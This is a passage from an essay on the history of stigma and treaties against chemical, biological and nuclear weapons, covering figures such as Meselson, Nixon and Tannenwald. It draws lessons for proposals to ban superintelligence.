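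The norm may also have worked indirectly, years earlier. Two Germans who wrote an account for the US Army after the war said that legal limits were partly responsible for the low priority Germany gave to chemical weapons, though they had reason to present their country as law-abiding. If they were right, the law helped leave the army badly prepared for gas warfare, and the norm would partly explain why its commanders then found gas impractical.

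Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason for restraint in Europe, though the norm also meant that few officers had planned to use gas. Price himself gives luck a good deal of credit. He writes that circumstances that might have led to use never arose, and that the resulting abstinence strengthened the stigma whatever its causes. At a US Senate hearing about Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, and nobody in the room knew why. People had come to treat the restraint as a moral precedent, although it may have begun only as caution.

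### Iraq and the Convention of 1993

Iraq broke the Protocol in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. Armies had not used gas on such a scale since the First World War and had never used nerve agents in battle. Iraq also used chemical weapons against its own Kurdish population. UN investigators confirmed the use in 1984 but had no power to stop it, and it continued. According to EUISS, the war showed that governments could neither investigate such a breach properly nor respond to it.

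Iraq was more careful in 1991, when it faced an American-led coalition that could do it severe damage. A military intelligence officer had expected that war to be chemical "probably from the very first hour", but Iraq did not use gas against the coalition. Like Japan and Italy, it had used gas against people who could not retaliate.

But Iraq's attacks on Iran did lead to new rules. In 1985 several states formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls on chemicals that could be used to make such weapons. Delegates in 1925 had judged such controls useless without a general ban on using the weapons, and by the 1980s that ban had existed for half a century. Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons had moved slowly since the 1970s. The United States put forward a draft in 1984, and the war gave negotiators a reason to hurry. They finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992.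 It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997.

The Convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and on 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that all of it had been destroyed. By April 2024 the Convention had 193 parties. A treaty that led governments to destroy so much seems, at first sight, deep in the sense Downs and colleagues use.

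Mattox thinks the great powers gave up less than this implies. He suggests they may have decided chemical weapons were more trouble than they were worth. A change of wind can blow gas back over the army that released it, masks and suits protect the enemy, and the weapons are dangerous to store and move. These drawbacks had existed since 1915, yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build combined stockpiles that may have exceeded 150,000 tonnes. Low military value therefore better explains why they could accept a ban than why they agreed to one in 1993. The end of the Cold War and the spread of chemical weapons to states like Iraq explain the timing better.

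By this time the stigma had critics. Price describes resistance from developing countries, some of which thought it hypocritical for the major powers to oppose the spread of chemical weapons while keeping their nuclear weapons. He also reports that some people in those countries said privately, but not officially, that death by gas was no worse than death by bullet or flame. This official silence is a good sign of a norm by the standard Finnemore and Sikkink use, because it suggests that governments expected to suffer for saying what some of their people thought.

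### Syria

The Syrian civil war is the clearest recent example of the stigma's power and limits. US President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government of consequences if it used chemical weapons. According to BackStory's history programme *Rules of Engagement*, around 60,000 Syrians had already died by then, nearly all by conventional means, without provoking a comparable threat.

The Syrian government used chemical weapons nonetheless, mostly against areas held by rebels. In October 2013, under heavy foreign pressure, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by the end of August 2014 the OPCW reported that the most dangerous category had been destroyed. Stigma alone would hardly have achieved this, since the United States had also threatened force. But it is hard to see why the United States would have made that threat over chemical weapons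 if nobody had thought them worse than other weapons.

Syrian forces then switched to chlorine, which they dropped from helicopters in barrel bombs. The Convention bans chlorine as a weapon, but Syria was allowed to keep its chlorine because the chemical has ordinary uses such as purifying water. There were also some further attacks with the nerve agent sarin, including one at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Other governments responded with sanctions and cruise missiles, and years later suspended Syria's rights under the Convention, but they could not agree on more. In November 2018 the Convention's five-yearly review conference failed because its members were so divided over the allegations of chemical weapons use.

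Price defended the taboo during the Syrian war in Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013). He doubts that dying from gas is intrinsically worse than other deaths in war, and he concedes that condemning gas helps make other weapons seem normal. He still thinks the taboo is worth upholding, since without it there might have been no outcry at all. If gas is no worse than shrapnel, horror alone did not produce the stigma, and another technology could be just as harmful without acquiring one.

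### How easy the ban was

Geoffrey Miller's claim that governments found gas fairly easy to ban once the public was revolted is true only of negotiating the Geneva Protocol. The delegates agreed on it in just six weeks, helped by the belief that the public expected it. Agreement was easy because the Protocol restricted governments so little. They could still make gas, store it, and use it on anyone who used it first.

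A ban on possessing chemical weapons took 78 years from the gas attack at Ypres to signature, another four to enter into force, and 26 more to destroy the declared stockpiles. The gas attacks had shocked people, but in 1997 the US Senate still approved the Convention by only 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Chambers reports in *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* that supporters had to overcome objections from the chemical industry and from conservatives who worried about North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria. The Convention is a closer precedent for Miller than the Protocol because he wants to stop people from building superintelligence at all, but its history is much less encouraging.

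Part of the delay was technical. Despite public revulsion, negotiators did not know how to ban a weapon whose ingredients were in every chemical plant. Experts at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, worked on this for several years after 1925 and chose to define a chemical weapon by its purpose, an approach now known as the general purpose criterion. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that suit that use. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine, but an army may not load it into a bomb. A ban on chlorine itself could not have worked, since industry produced over 59 million tonnes of it in 2012.

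The Trench records that the experts had this definition ready for the disarmament conference that met from 1932 to 1934, so the remaining sixty years of delay had political causes. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium blames the conference's failure on Japan's invasion of China, Italy's designs on Ethiopia and rearmament in Europe. After 1945, the Cold War and nuclear weapons made gas a lower priority. The public still disliked gas throughout those years, but not enough to get governments to give up their stocks.

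## Biological weapons: scientists, a presidential decision and a treaty without inspection

Governments agreed to give up germ weapons in 1972, two decades before they agreed to give up gas. Public revulsion doesn't easily explain why germ weapons came first. Gas had injured more than a million soldiers in the First World War, while few people had ever seen a germ weapon. The protests of the 1960s were also mostly about chemicals.

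### A Polish amendment

Germ weapons entered international law at the Geneva conference of 1925, when they were added to an American proposal about gas. The Polish delegate, General Casimir Sosnkowski, asked that any decision on materials for chemical warfare "should apply equally to the materials employed for bacteriological warfare". According to The Trench, diplomats had never before accepted biological weapons as a separate category for an international agreement. No mass movement had asked for this. The delegates thought the world expected a firm statement about gas, and they included germs in it.

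The resulting Geneva Protocol did not restrain Japan, although the Japanese ambassador had observed during the talks that an export ban would imply that international law already prohibited the use of bacteria. Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, and during the Second World War its army spread plague and other diseases in China. The Trench says nobody has ever violated the Protocol with biological weapons, but this is true of Japan only because it was not yet a party.

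The United States had not ratified the Protocol either, and its policy became more permissive. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* records that in 1950 the country intended to use gas only in retaliation. From 1956 it was prepared to use both chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make its forces more effective, so no taboo constrained its policy.

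### Five thousand scientists

The biologist Matthew Meselson came across biological weapons in 1963, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him for the summer. During a tour of Fort Detrick, the Army's germ warfare centre in Maryland, a colonel told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls thinking that a cheap weapon of mass killing would help the United States' weaker rivals most. He thought the country should want such weapons to stay so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them.

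He began writing papers for officials. Fisher, the agency's deputy director, wrote in the memorandum *Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* that the agency had been studying limits on these weapons since November 1963. Work inside the government therefore started before the public controversy.

Scientists began to protest openly after American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In January 1966 a group of 29, including Meselson, said that using chemical and biological weapons against a country's civilians "does not serve our national interest, and is immoral", as The Harvard Crimson reported. A larger petition reached the White House on 14 February 1967. The press release *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967) reports more than 5,000 signatories, including 17 Nobel Prize winners.

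President Lyndon Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, summarised the petition's demands the same day in a memorandum, *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Hornig, 1967). The signatories wanted a White House study, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first. Hornig recommended only the promise on first use, with an exception for riot gases and herbicides. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had earlier agreed with a similar statement but did not want to press it against the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. Johnson marked neither of the options Hornig gave him.

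The petition showed that many scientists shared an attitude, and publicising it helped them learn how many colleagues agreed. That knowledge was a step towards a professional norm, but the petition reveals little about what the public thought. Even with many distinguished supporters, the scientists could not get a decision from the president.

### Anger about chemicals, concessions on germs

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army had been testing nerve gas. *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) describes how the accident, together with press coverage and the war in Vietnam, turned a specialist concern into a public controversy. In spring 1969 Congress held hearings on how the Army tested, stored, moved and disposed of chemical weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove all $16 million authorised for offensive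 chemical and biological research. Amendments that August restricted open-air tests of lethal agents and required the defence secretary to report to Congress twice a year.

President Richard Nixon announced his new policy on 25 November 1969. He gave up most where the protests had been weakest.

| Weapon | Public controversy in the late 1960s | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tear gas and herbicides | Intense, because of Vietnam | Continue using them |
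| Nerve gas and other lethal chemicals | Intense, because of accidents, testing and transport | Keep the stockpile but never use it first |
| Germ weapons | Less, and usually as part of a wider protest | Renounce them entirely and destroy the stockpile |

Public pressure may therefore explain why Nixon wanted to make a concession, but it doesn't explain well why he chose to give up biological weapons. Wright suggests the policy was partly a compromise, which met some of the critics' demands by abandoning the weapons with the least military use.

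Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1968, while the Soviet bloc and many non-aligned countries wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. A separate treaty was easier for armed forces to accept because it let them keep their chemical weapons.

Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a similar separation inside the government. He had asked for the policy review that led to Nixon's decision, according to the State Department's summary of the official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two different programmes together. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolished the term on the day of Nixon's announcement.

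The British draft treaty does not seem to have been the main reason for the review. Minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019) show that on 30 October the officials preparing the decision still had to ask for the draft to be included as a specific issue. Nixon endorsed it less than four weeks later.

### What Nixon had to gain

Historians have many of the internal papers, but Wright finds the precise reasons for Nixon's decision unclear. The National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on CW–BW*, a staff summary from October 1969, said the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. Officials could therefore support the same decision for different reasons.

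One reason was that the armed forces had little use for germs. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick struggled to get any of the services to buy its weapons. To decide how many aircraft to send, an air force planner needs to know how many germs it takes to infect a person. The Army had an accurate figure for tularaemia (rabbit fever) because it had infected hundreds of volunteers and then treated them. Even so, as far as Meselson knows, the Air Force did not buy the tularaemia weapon.

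Low military value only partly explains Nixon's decision to renounce germ weapons. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002), a longer study by the biological weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, examines the decision and some of its unintended consequences. His review for Issues in Science and Technology, *Biological warfare*, notes that secret American field trials had shown germs could kill on a huge scale. He thinks defence planners feared that poor countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By renouncing germ weapons, Nixon sent the misleading message that they were not worth having.

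These two explanations are compatible. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, argued at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969 that germ weapons added little to the power of a country with hydrogen bombs but could add a great deal to the power of one without them. Wright thinks this argument may have been decisive. If so, the case fits the realist prediction well, since the United States stood to gain more from other countries' restraint than it lost by its own.

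Renouncing germ weapons also gave American diplomats something to offer while the herbicide spraying in Vietnam continued. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned in a letter included in the State Department's summaries that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy. In November Sweden introduced a UN resolution declaring that the Geneva Protocol covered chemicals such as those the Americans were using in Vietnam. Only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting against it.

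Most likely, criticism at home and abroad made a concession attractive in 1969, and military calculation determined which weapon to give up. Expert advice linked the two by giving officials a reason to see renunciation as an advantage.

### The decision on toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Chemists can synthesise some of them, so officials could classify them as either chemical or biological. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins. The State Department wanted to renounce them all because, as Meselson recalls, it would look bad for the United States to want to kill people with toxins. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, recommended renouncing toxins that came from organisms but allowing synthetic ones.

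Meselson, who had known Kissinger at Harvard, sent him a paper arguing for a complete ban. Its section on the president's credibility quoted a question from a newspaper editorial: how could Nixon renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism? In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only thing that had mattered to the president.

If Meselson's account is right, it is unusually direct evidence that fear of embarrassment changed a weapons policy. Wright also reports that members of Congress had criticised the omission. But Meselson was recalling, more than fifty years later, what someone else had told him about Nixon's thinking. In the same account, Kissinger added that nobody cared much about toxins anyway, so fear of embarrassment may have been enough to change the policy because the weapons mattered so little.

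### Advocacy without a campaign of stigma

Meselson wanted to get rid of biological weapons, but he did not try to start a national conversation about their horrors because he worried that publicity would give somebody the idea of building one. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists two of his policy papers from 1969 and 1970 as written for private circulation. He did, however, speak at the scientists' press conference in 1966.

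Meselson's private argument was about national advantage, and his access to Kissinger owed a good deal to luck. The two used to eat lunch in the same building, and they happened to meet on an airport ramp soon after Nixon chose Kissinger as his adviser. Meselson doubts that most people could repeat his success by going directly to top officials.

This history therefore gives limited support to Geoffrey Miller's view that stigma must come first. Scientists and officials already disapproved of germ weapons, and some called their use immoral. But there is little sign that the public had come to see the people at Fort Detrick as evil, and the decisive arguments would have persuaded even officials who had no moral objection.

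### A treaty without inspectors

In the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty and proposed a draft on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped by signalling that the United States was willing to negotiate. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention that September. It opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

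The Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Like the later ban on chemical weapons, it defines them largely by purpose, but scientists can use the same anthrax culture to test a vaccine or make a bomb. Nixon's rules allowed American scientists to study offensive uses of germs where defence required it. Wright notes that whether research was permissible therefore depended on the researchers' motive, which inspectors cannot observe.

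When Britain proposed the treaty, it said that verification was not technically possible, and the Convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson later led an investigation there and helped show that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992.

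The cover-up is evidence that Soviet leaders expected condemnation. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, a norm existed, because the government felt it had to hide what it was doing. The norm affected what Soviet officials said in public but did not stop them from building the weapons. The lie would have been harder to sustain if foreign inspectors had been entitled to visit Sverdlovsk, though they might still have struggled to prove what a laboratory was for.

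### The failure of 2001

The Soviet revelations gave governments a reason to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The talks collapsed in 2001 after George W. Bush's new administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, blames the American drug industry's trade association. He says it assumed, without asking its members, that visits would harm them. When he raised the subject with Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, Vagelos said the industry would welcome verification because its factories held few secrets, but that companies would not open their research laboratories. By then the United States had withdrawn from the talks. One executive can't speak for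 a whole industry, and the exception for laboratories is important because weapons research can also take place there.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, attribute the failure to a lack of political will among major powers. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection suggests another reason, since a government may want others to comply but fear what inspectors would learn. The two explanations are hard to separate in this case. Weak oversight is not unusual in arms control. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements they examined, made between 1817 and 2021, had no oversight.

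### Whether the unchecked treaty still works

Defenders of the Convention can reply that no government now openly claims to have biological weapons, and that none are confirmed to have been used on a battlefield since the treaty took effect. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins before the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them.

Meselson thinks a treaty helps even without verification. He learned the argument from a former Soviet negotiator. If there is no treaty, officials considering a secret germ programme can discuss only its cost and military value. If there is one, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen to other negotiations if the secret gets out. The treaty makes exposure more damaging, though no more likely. The Soviet programme shows that this deterrent may not be enough. Meselson also warns that a weak inspection system could do harm by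 showing governments how easily they could cheat.

The Convention deserves more credit for the end of open possession of biological weapons than for how rarely they have been used. The United States had been willing to use germ weapons since 1956, but there is no good evidence that it ever used them in war, even before Nixon renounced them. The practical drawbacks that discouraged the American armed services may have restrained other armies too.

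The way governments treated possession changed more clearly. In the 1960s Fort Detrick's work was publicly known and the United States claimed the right to make germ weapons. Since the Convention, governments that wanted such weapons have hidden their programmes or called them defensive. Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme without defending it and ordered it to end, but foreign inspectors have never had access to Russia's main military biological laboratories to check that it did.

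## Nuclear weapons: a taboo on use, mass protest and partial treaties

The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons, because its armed services hardly wanted them. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of what public feeling can achieve, because the governments that own them consider them vital. Despite decades of protest, none of those governments has joined a treaty that bans them. But nobody has used one in war since August 1945, and governments have agreed to some limits on testing, on which countries may have nuclear weapons, and on which missiles may carry them. Public opinion mattered much more to some of these outcomes than to others.

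### Alarm without agreement in 1946

People feared the atomic bomb before they felt disgust at it. Tannenwald (2005) reports in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that about 86 per cent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Only pacifists, a few church leaders and some atomic scientists protested. But many people expected the next major war to be fought with atomic weapons and to destroy whole cities.

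Their fear made radical ideas respectable. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which the United States based its Baruch Plan of 1946, proposed a UN authority that would own and run every mine, refinery and plant producing the raw materials for bombs. It would also supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, find that such schemes won wide support, even from sceptics, but that this support was "tenuous and fleeting". The scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for international control, and their new fame got them a hearing.

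The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about what should happen first. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and they wanted no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviets wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls. They were already working on their own bomb, which they tested in 1949.

The plan's failure is weak evidence about the effect of stigma, because few people in 1946 thought using the bomb had been wrong. Moral revulsion might have made American leaders more willing to disarm first, but it could hardly have put the same pressure on Stalin, who did not face voters.

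### How a taboo on use grew

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that nobody should be the first to use nuclear weapons, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. In her account, protest movements spread this belief from below, and rival governments spread it by condemning each other's nuclear weapons. Individual leaders' moral objections also strengthened it, as did habit, because each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made a future strike harder to justify.

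In 1945 people could have come to see the atomic bomb as one more weapon for bombing cities, as the US Air Force assumed, or as a weapon like poison gas. A group of atomic scientists hoped in the Franck report of June 1945, before the United States dropped the bomb, that "public opinion would disapprove" of its use, as with gas. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department ran a publicity campaign to play them down. Tannenwald thinks officials were uneasy that people would see radiation as a kind of poison.

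President Harry Truman, who had ordered the bombings, stopped them the day after Nagasaki. He told his cabinet that "wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible". The next year he put the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. He later began an enormous nuclear build-up, but his early decisions led the American government to treat the bomb differently from other weapons.

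The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, called for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who drafted the original phrase, later said he had mainly been thinking of biological weapons.

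Some of the moral pressure came from the Soviet Union, which was building its own bombs. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s it proposed bans on using nuclear weapons, which suited it while the United States was far ahead. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition to ban the bomb, the Stockholm appeal, which according to Tannenwald 500 million people signed. American leaders regarded Soviet proposals as propaganda, which they largely were. But the appeal was popular, and both superpowers felt they had to attend disarmament talks to keep up appearances.

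### A government that wanted the taboo gone

The best evidence that the taboo restrained anyone comes from officials who resented it. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration wanted to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield because they were cheaper than large armies. In April 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" attached to atomic weapons. That October the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the government must "manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". The same month, the administration made it official policy to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

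Dulles also campaigned in public, arguing that atomic bombs differed from the bombs dropped on German cities only in being more destructive, and that newer designs could limit radiation to the target. Western governments spread propaganda in favour of nuclear weapons, some of which they knew was false, and kept peace groups under surveillance.

The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars. If the United States used them, he said, it would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". He added that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought such weapons wrong for religious reasons. In 1958 Eisenhower estimated that half of American opinion and up to two-thirds of the world opposed his nuclear strategy. That August he said the new hydrogen bombs were tremendously powerful,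 but less so than world opinion.

Such records are rare in the history of arms control. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted the option of using nuclear weapons, did not share the moral objection, and complained in private that public opinion constrained them. They had no reason to invent the complaint, since they were not speaking to an outside audience. They also spent five years trying to change public opinion, which makes it unlikely that they were using it as an excuse for a decision they had reached on other grounds.

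"Norm" fits the papers better than "taboo", because Eisenhower's administration considered nuclear strikes several times. Tannenwald uses "taboo" partly because the officials did, and partly because she thinks such strikes became close to unthinkable from the 1960s onwards.

### Why the taboo did not become law

No nuclear power is bound by a treaty that bans all use of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly has repeatedly declared their use illegal, but the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against such resolutions. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that using them would generally break the law, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

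Governments have accepted narrower limits. The United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against members of Latin America's nuclear-free zone. In 1978 it and other nuclear powers gave political assurances to states that had renounced such weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tannenwald argues that each promise adds another forum in which a government would have to defend a nuclear strike. In her account, the moral objection came before the partial legal limits, the order Geoffrey Miller expects. But after eighty years the limits still leave the main threat in place, because the nuclear powers base their defence on it.

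### Taboo or prudence

A simpler explanation for the absence of nuclear war is that both superpowers could retaliate. Tannenwald replies that this stalemate set in only during the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared. In the 1950s the United States considered nuclear strikes against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, in Korea, in Vietnam during the siege of the French base at Dien Bien Phu, and against China during the Taiwan crises.

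However, China and North Korea had a Soviet ally that could have attacked American allies in Europe. The United States had few atomic bombs at first, and Korea had few suitable targets for them. Tannenwald lists scarcity, lack of readiness, deterrence and chance among the possible reasons for early restraint. She adds that restraint can become an obligation whatever its original cause, much as customary law grows from practice.

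The political scientist T. V. Paul takes a middle position. He prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders respect because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and might encourage others to do the same. Such leaders weigh disapproval against the benefits of using the weapon and could decide to accept it, which describes Eisenhower and Dulles rather well. The disagreement matters most in an emergency, since a leader who respects a tradition may abandon it when the stakes are high enough, while one who feels a taboo would not think of using the weapon.

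### What people accept when the bomb promises an advantage

American polls began to show majority support for a policy of no first use in the mid-1950s, according to Tannenwald. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, reports that approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015. But people answering these questions did not have to consider giving anything up, so political scientists have written scenarios in which refusing to use the bomb would require a sacrifice.

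*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports an experiment in which Americans read a fictional news report about a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that a conventional attack was either as likely to succeed as a nuclear one or less likely. Differences between the groups' answers therefore show the effect of nuclear weapons' military advantage.

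The second experiment, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), recreated Truman's choice with Iran as the enemy. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read that Iran had attacked a US warship in the Persian Gulf and that Congress had declared war (Stanford News, 2017). The president could send troops to march on Tehran, losing 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to force a surrender. One group read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and another that it would kill two million.

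Schwartz (2024) later tested whether people judge a foreign country's nuclear strike more harshly than their own country's. He surveyed people in the United States and India, and varied which country used the weapon.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | How likely a conventional strike was to succeed | About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half when it was twice as likely to work |
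| Sagan and Valentino | Whether the bomb killed 100,000 or two million civilians | About 60 per cent approved of the bombing in both versions |
| Schwartz | Whether the respondents' own country or a foreign one used the bomb | Between 37 and 54 per cent supported foreign use, and support was no lower when an ally or partner used it |

These results do not seem to show a taboo among the general public. Press and colleagues conclude that people judge nuclear weapons mainly by whether they work. Most of those who opposed a strike seemed to fear setting a precedent for other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. In the Iran experiment, a twentyfold increase in civilian deaths hardly changed the approval rate. Sagan told a Harvard audience that this was politically very significant, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017).

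When Sagan and Valentino asked people which option they themselves would choose, however, support for the bomb fell from about 56 to 48 per cent as the death toll rose to two million. Some respondents would evidently have chosen the invasion but were willing to back a president who chose the bomb.

The experiments have other limits. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios leave out real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using actual statements by Donald Trump that challenged nuclear norms. The fictional reports also present a nuclear strike as an ordinary option for the president, which may suggest to readers that responsible people consider it acceptable. Schwartz points out in Lawfare that none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons with which to strike back.

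Later work suggests that the public may not have a single attitude to the use of nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, with variations of the Iran scenario. Answers depended heavily on the context and the person, and the researchers examined political identity, gender and how punitive people were. They warn against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid nuclear weapons.

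Tannenwald could still be right despite these findings, because polls alone are not enough to determine whether a norm exists. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint is that people think of nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones. The fear of setting a precedent gives her some support, since using a nuclear bomb would set no precedent if people saw it as just a bigger bomb.

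NSC 68, a major 1950 US policy paper that Schwartz quotes, predicted that Americans would "probably rally" behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that it was just. It predicted that such doubts would be more common abroad, especially in Western Europe. Schwartz's results suggest that such fears of foreign opinion may be exaggerated today. But even a mistaken fear of outrage can restrain leaders, because they act on the reaction they expect.

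Given these experiments, polls taken in calm times may overstate the stigma that a treaty would depend on. A public that opposes a technology in general may accept it once a government says it will save soldiers' lives. Superintelligence could gain support in the same way if a government described it as the only means of winning a war.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

Nuclear testing drew much more protest than stockpiling because it harmed people in peacetime. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout made people ill in the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

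Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products and animal bones, which gave parents far from any battlefield a reason to object to nuclear tests. In a radio appeal in April 1957, the physician Albert Schweitzer called for an end to testing. That November, the new National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* asking people to put loyalty to humanity above national interests. In Britain, 5,000 people attended a meeting of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in February 1958. Other protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into testing zones.

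Radiation also changed how people saw the bomb. Tannenwald argues that protesters helped persuade the public to see it less as a large explosive and more as something like a chemical or biological weapon. The War Department had worried about this comparison in 1945.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. Tannenwald attributes the moratorium to mobilised public opinion, and Eisenhower's remarks in August 1958 support her. But the moratorium was not a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 despite world opinion. The United States soon followed.

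The movement was several years old by then, so its existence alone does not explain why a treaty came in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, made both leaders more interested in an agreement. They also gave up on a complete ban, which would have needed inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors on anyone's territory because other countries could detect such tests from a distance.

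President John F. Kennedy then had to win over his own country. In June 1963 he gave a speech at American University in Washington asking Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and to peace. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty the next month. It needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and military leaders had doubts. Kennedy promised to continue underground testing and encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty. One of its organisers was Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE who had carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Public support rose in polls over the summer, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

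Public opinion therefore pushed the US government in the 1950s, but by 1963 the government was leading opinion. Kennedy's job was easier because SANE and other groups had spent years explaining fallout and their organisers were ready to help. Public pressure is a weaker explanation for Soviet policy, since Soviet citizens could not campaign freely. The Soviet government may have cared about opinion abroad, but it had ignored that opinion in 1961.

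The 1963 test ban treaty addressed fallout, which had frightened people most, but did not limit the arms race. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The mass movement declined once the fallout did. The negotiators had found a limit that satisfied the public and was acceptable to both armed forces, but the treaty was only a modest success if judged by how much it changed what states did.

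### Non-proliferation as a bargain

Of the nuclear treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) arguably had the greatest effect and owed the least to mass protest. Ireland raised the idea at the UN in 1958, and the American and Soviet governments drafted most of the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed to renounce them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that all parties would negotiate towards disarmament. The five states that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons in the meantime.

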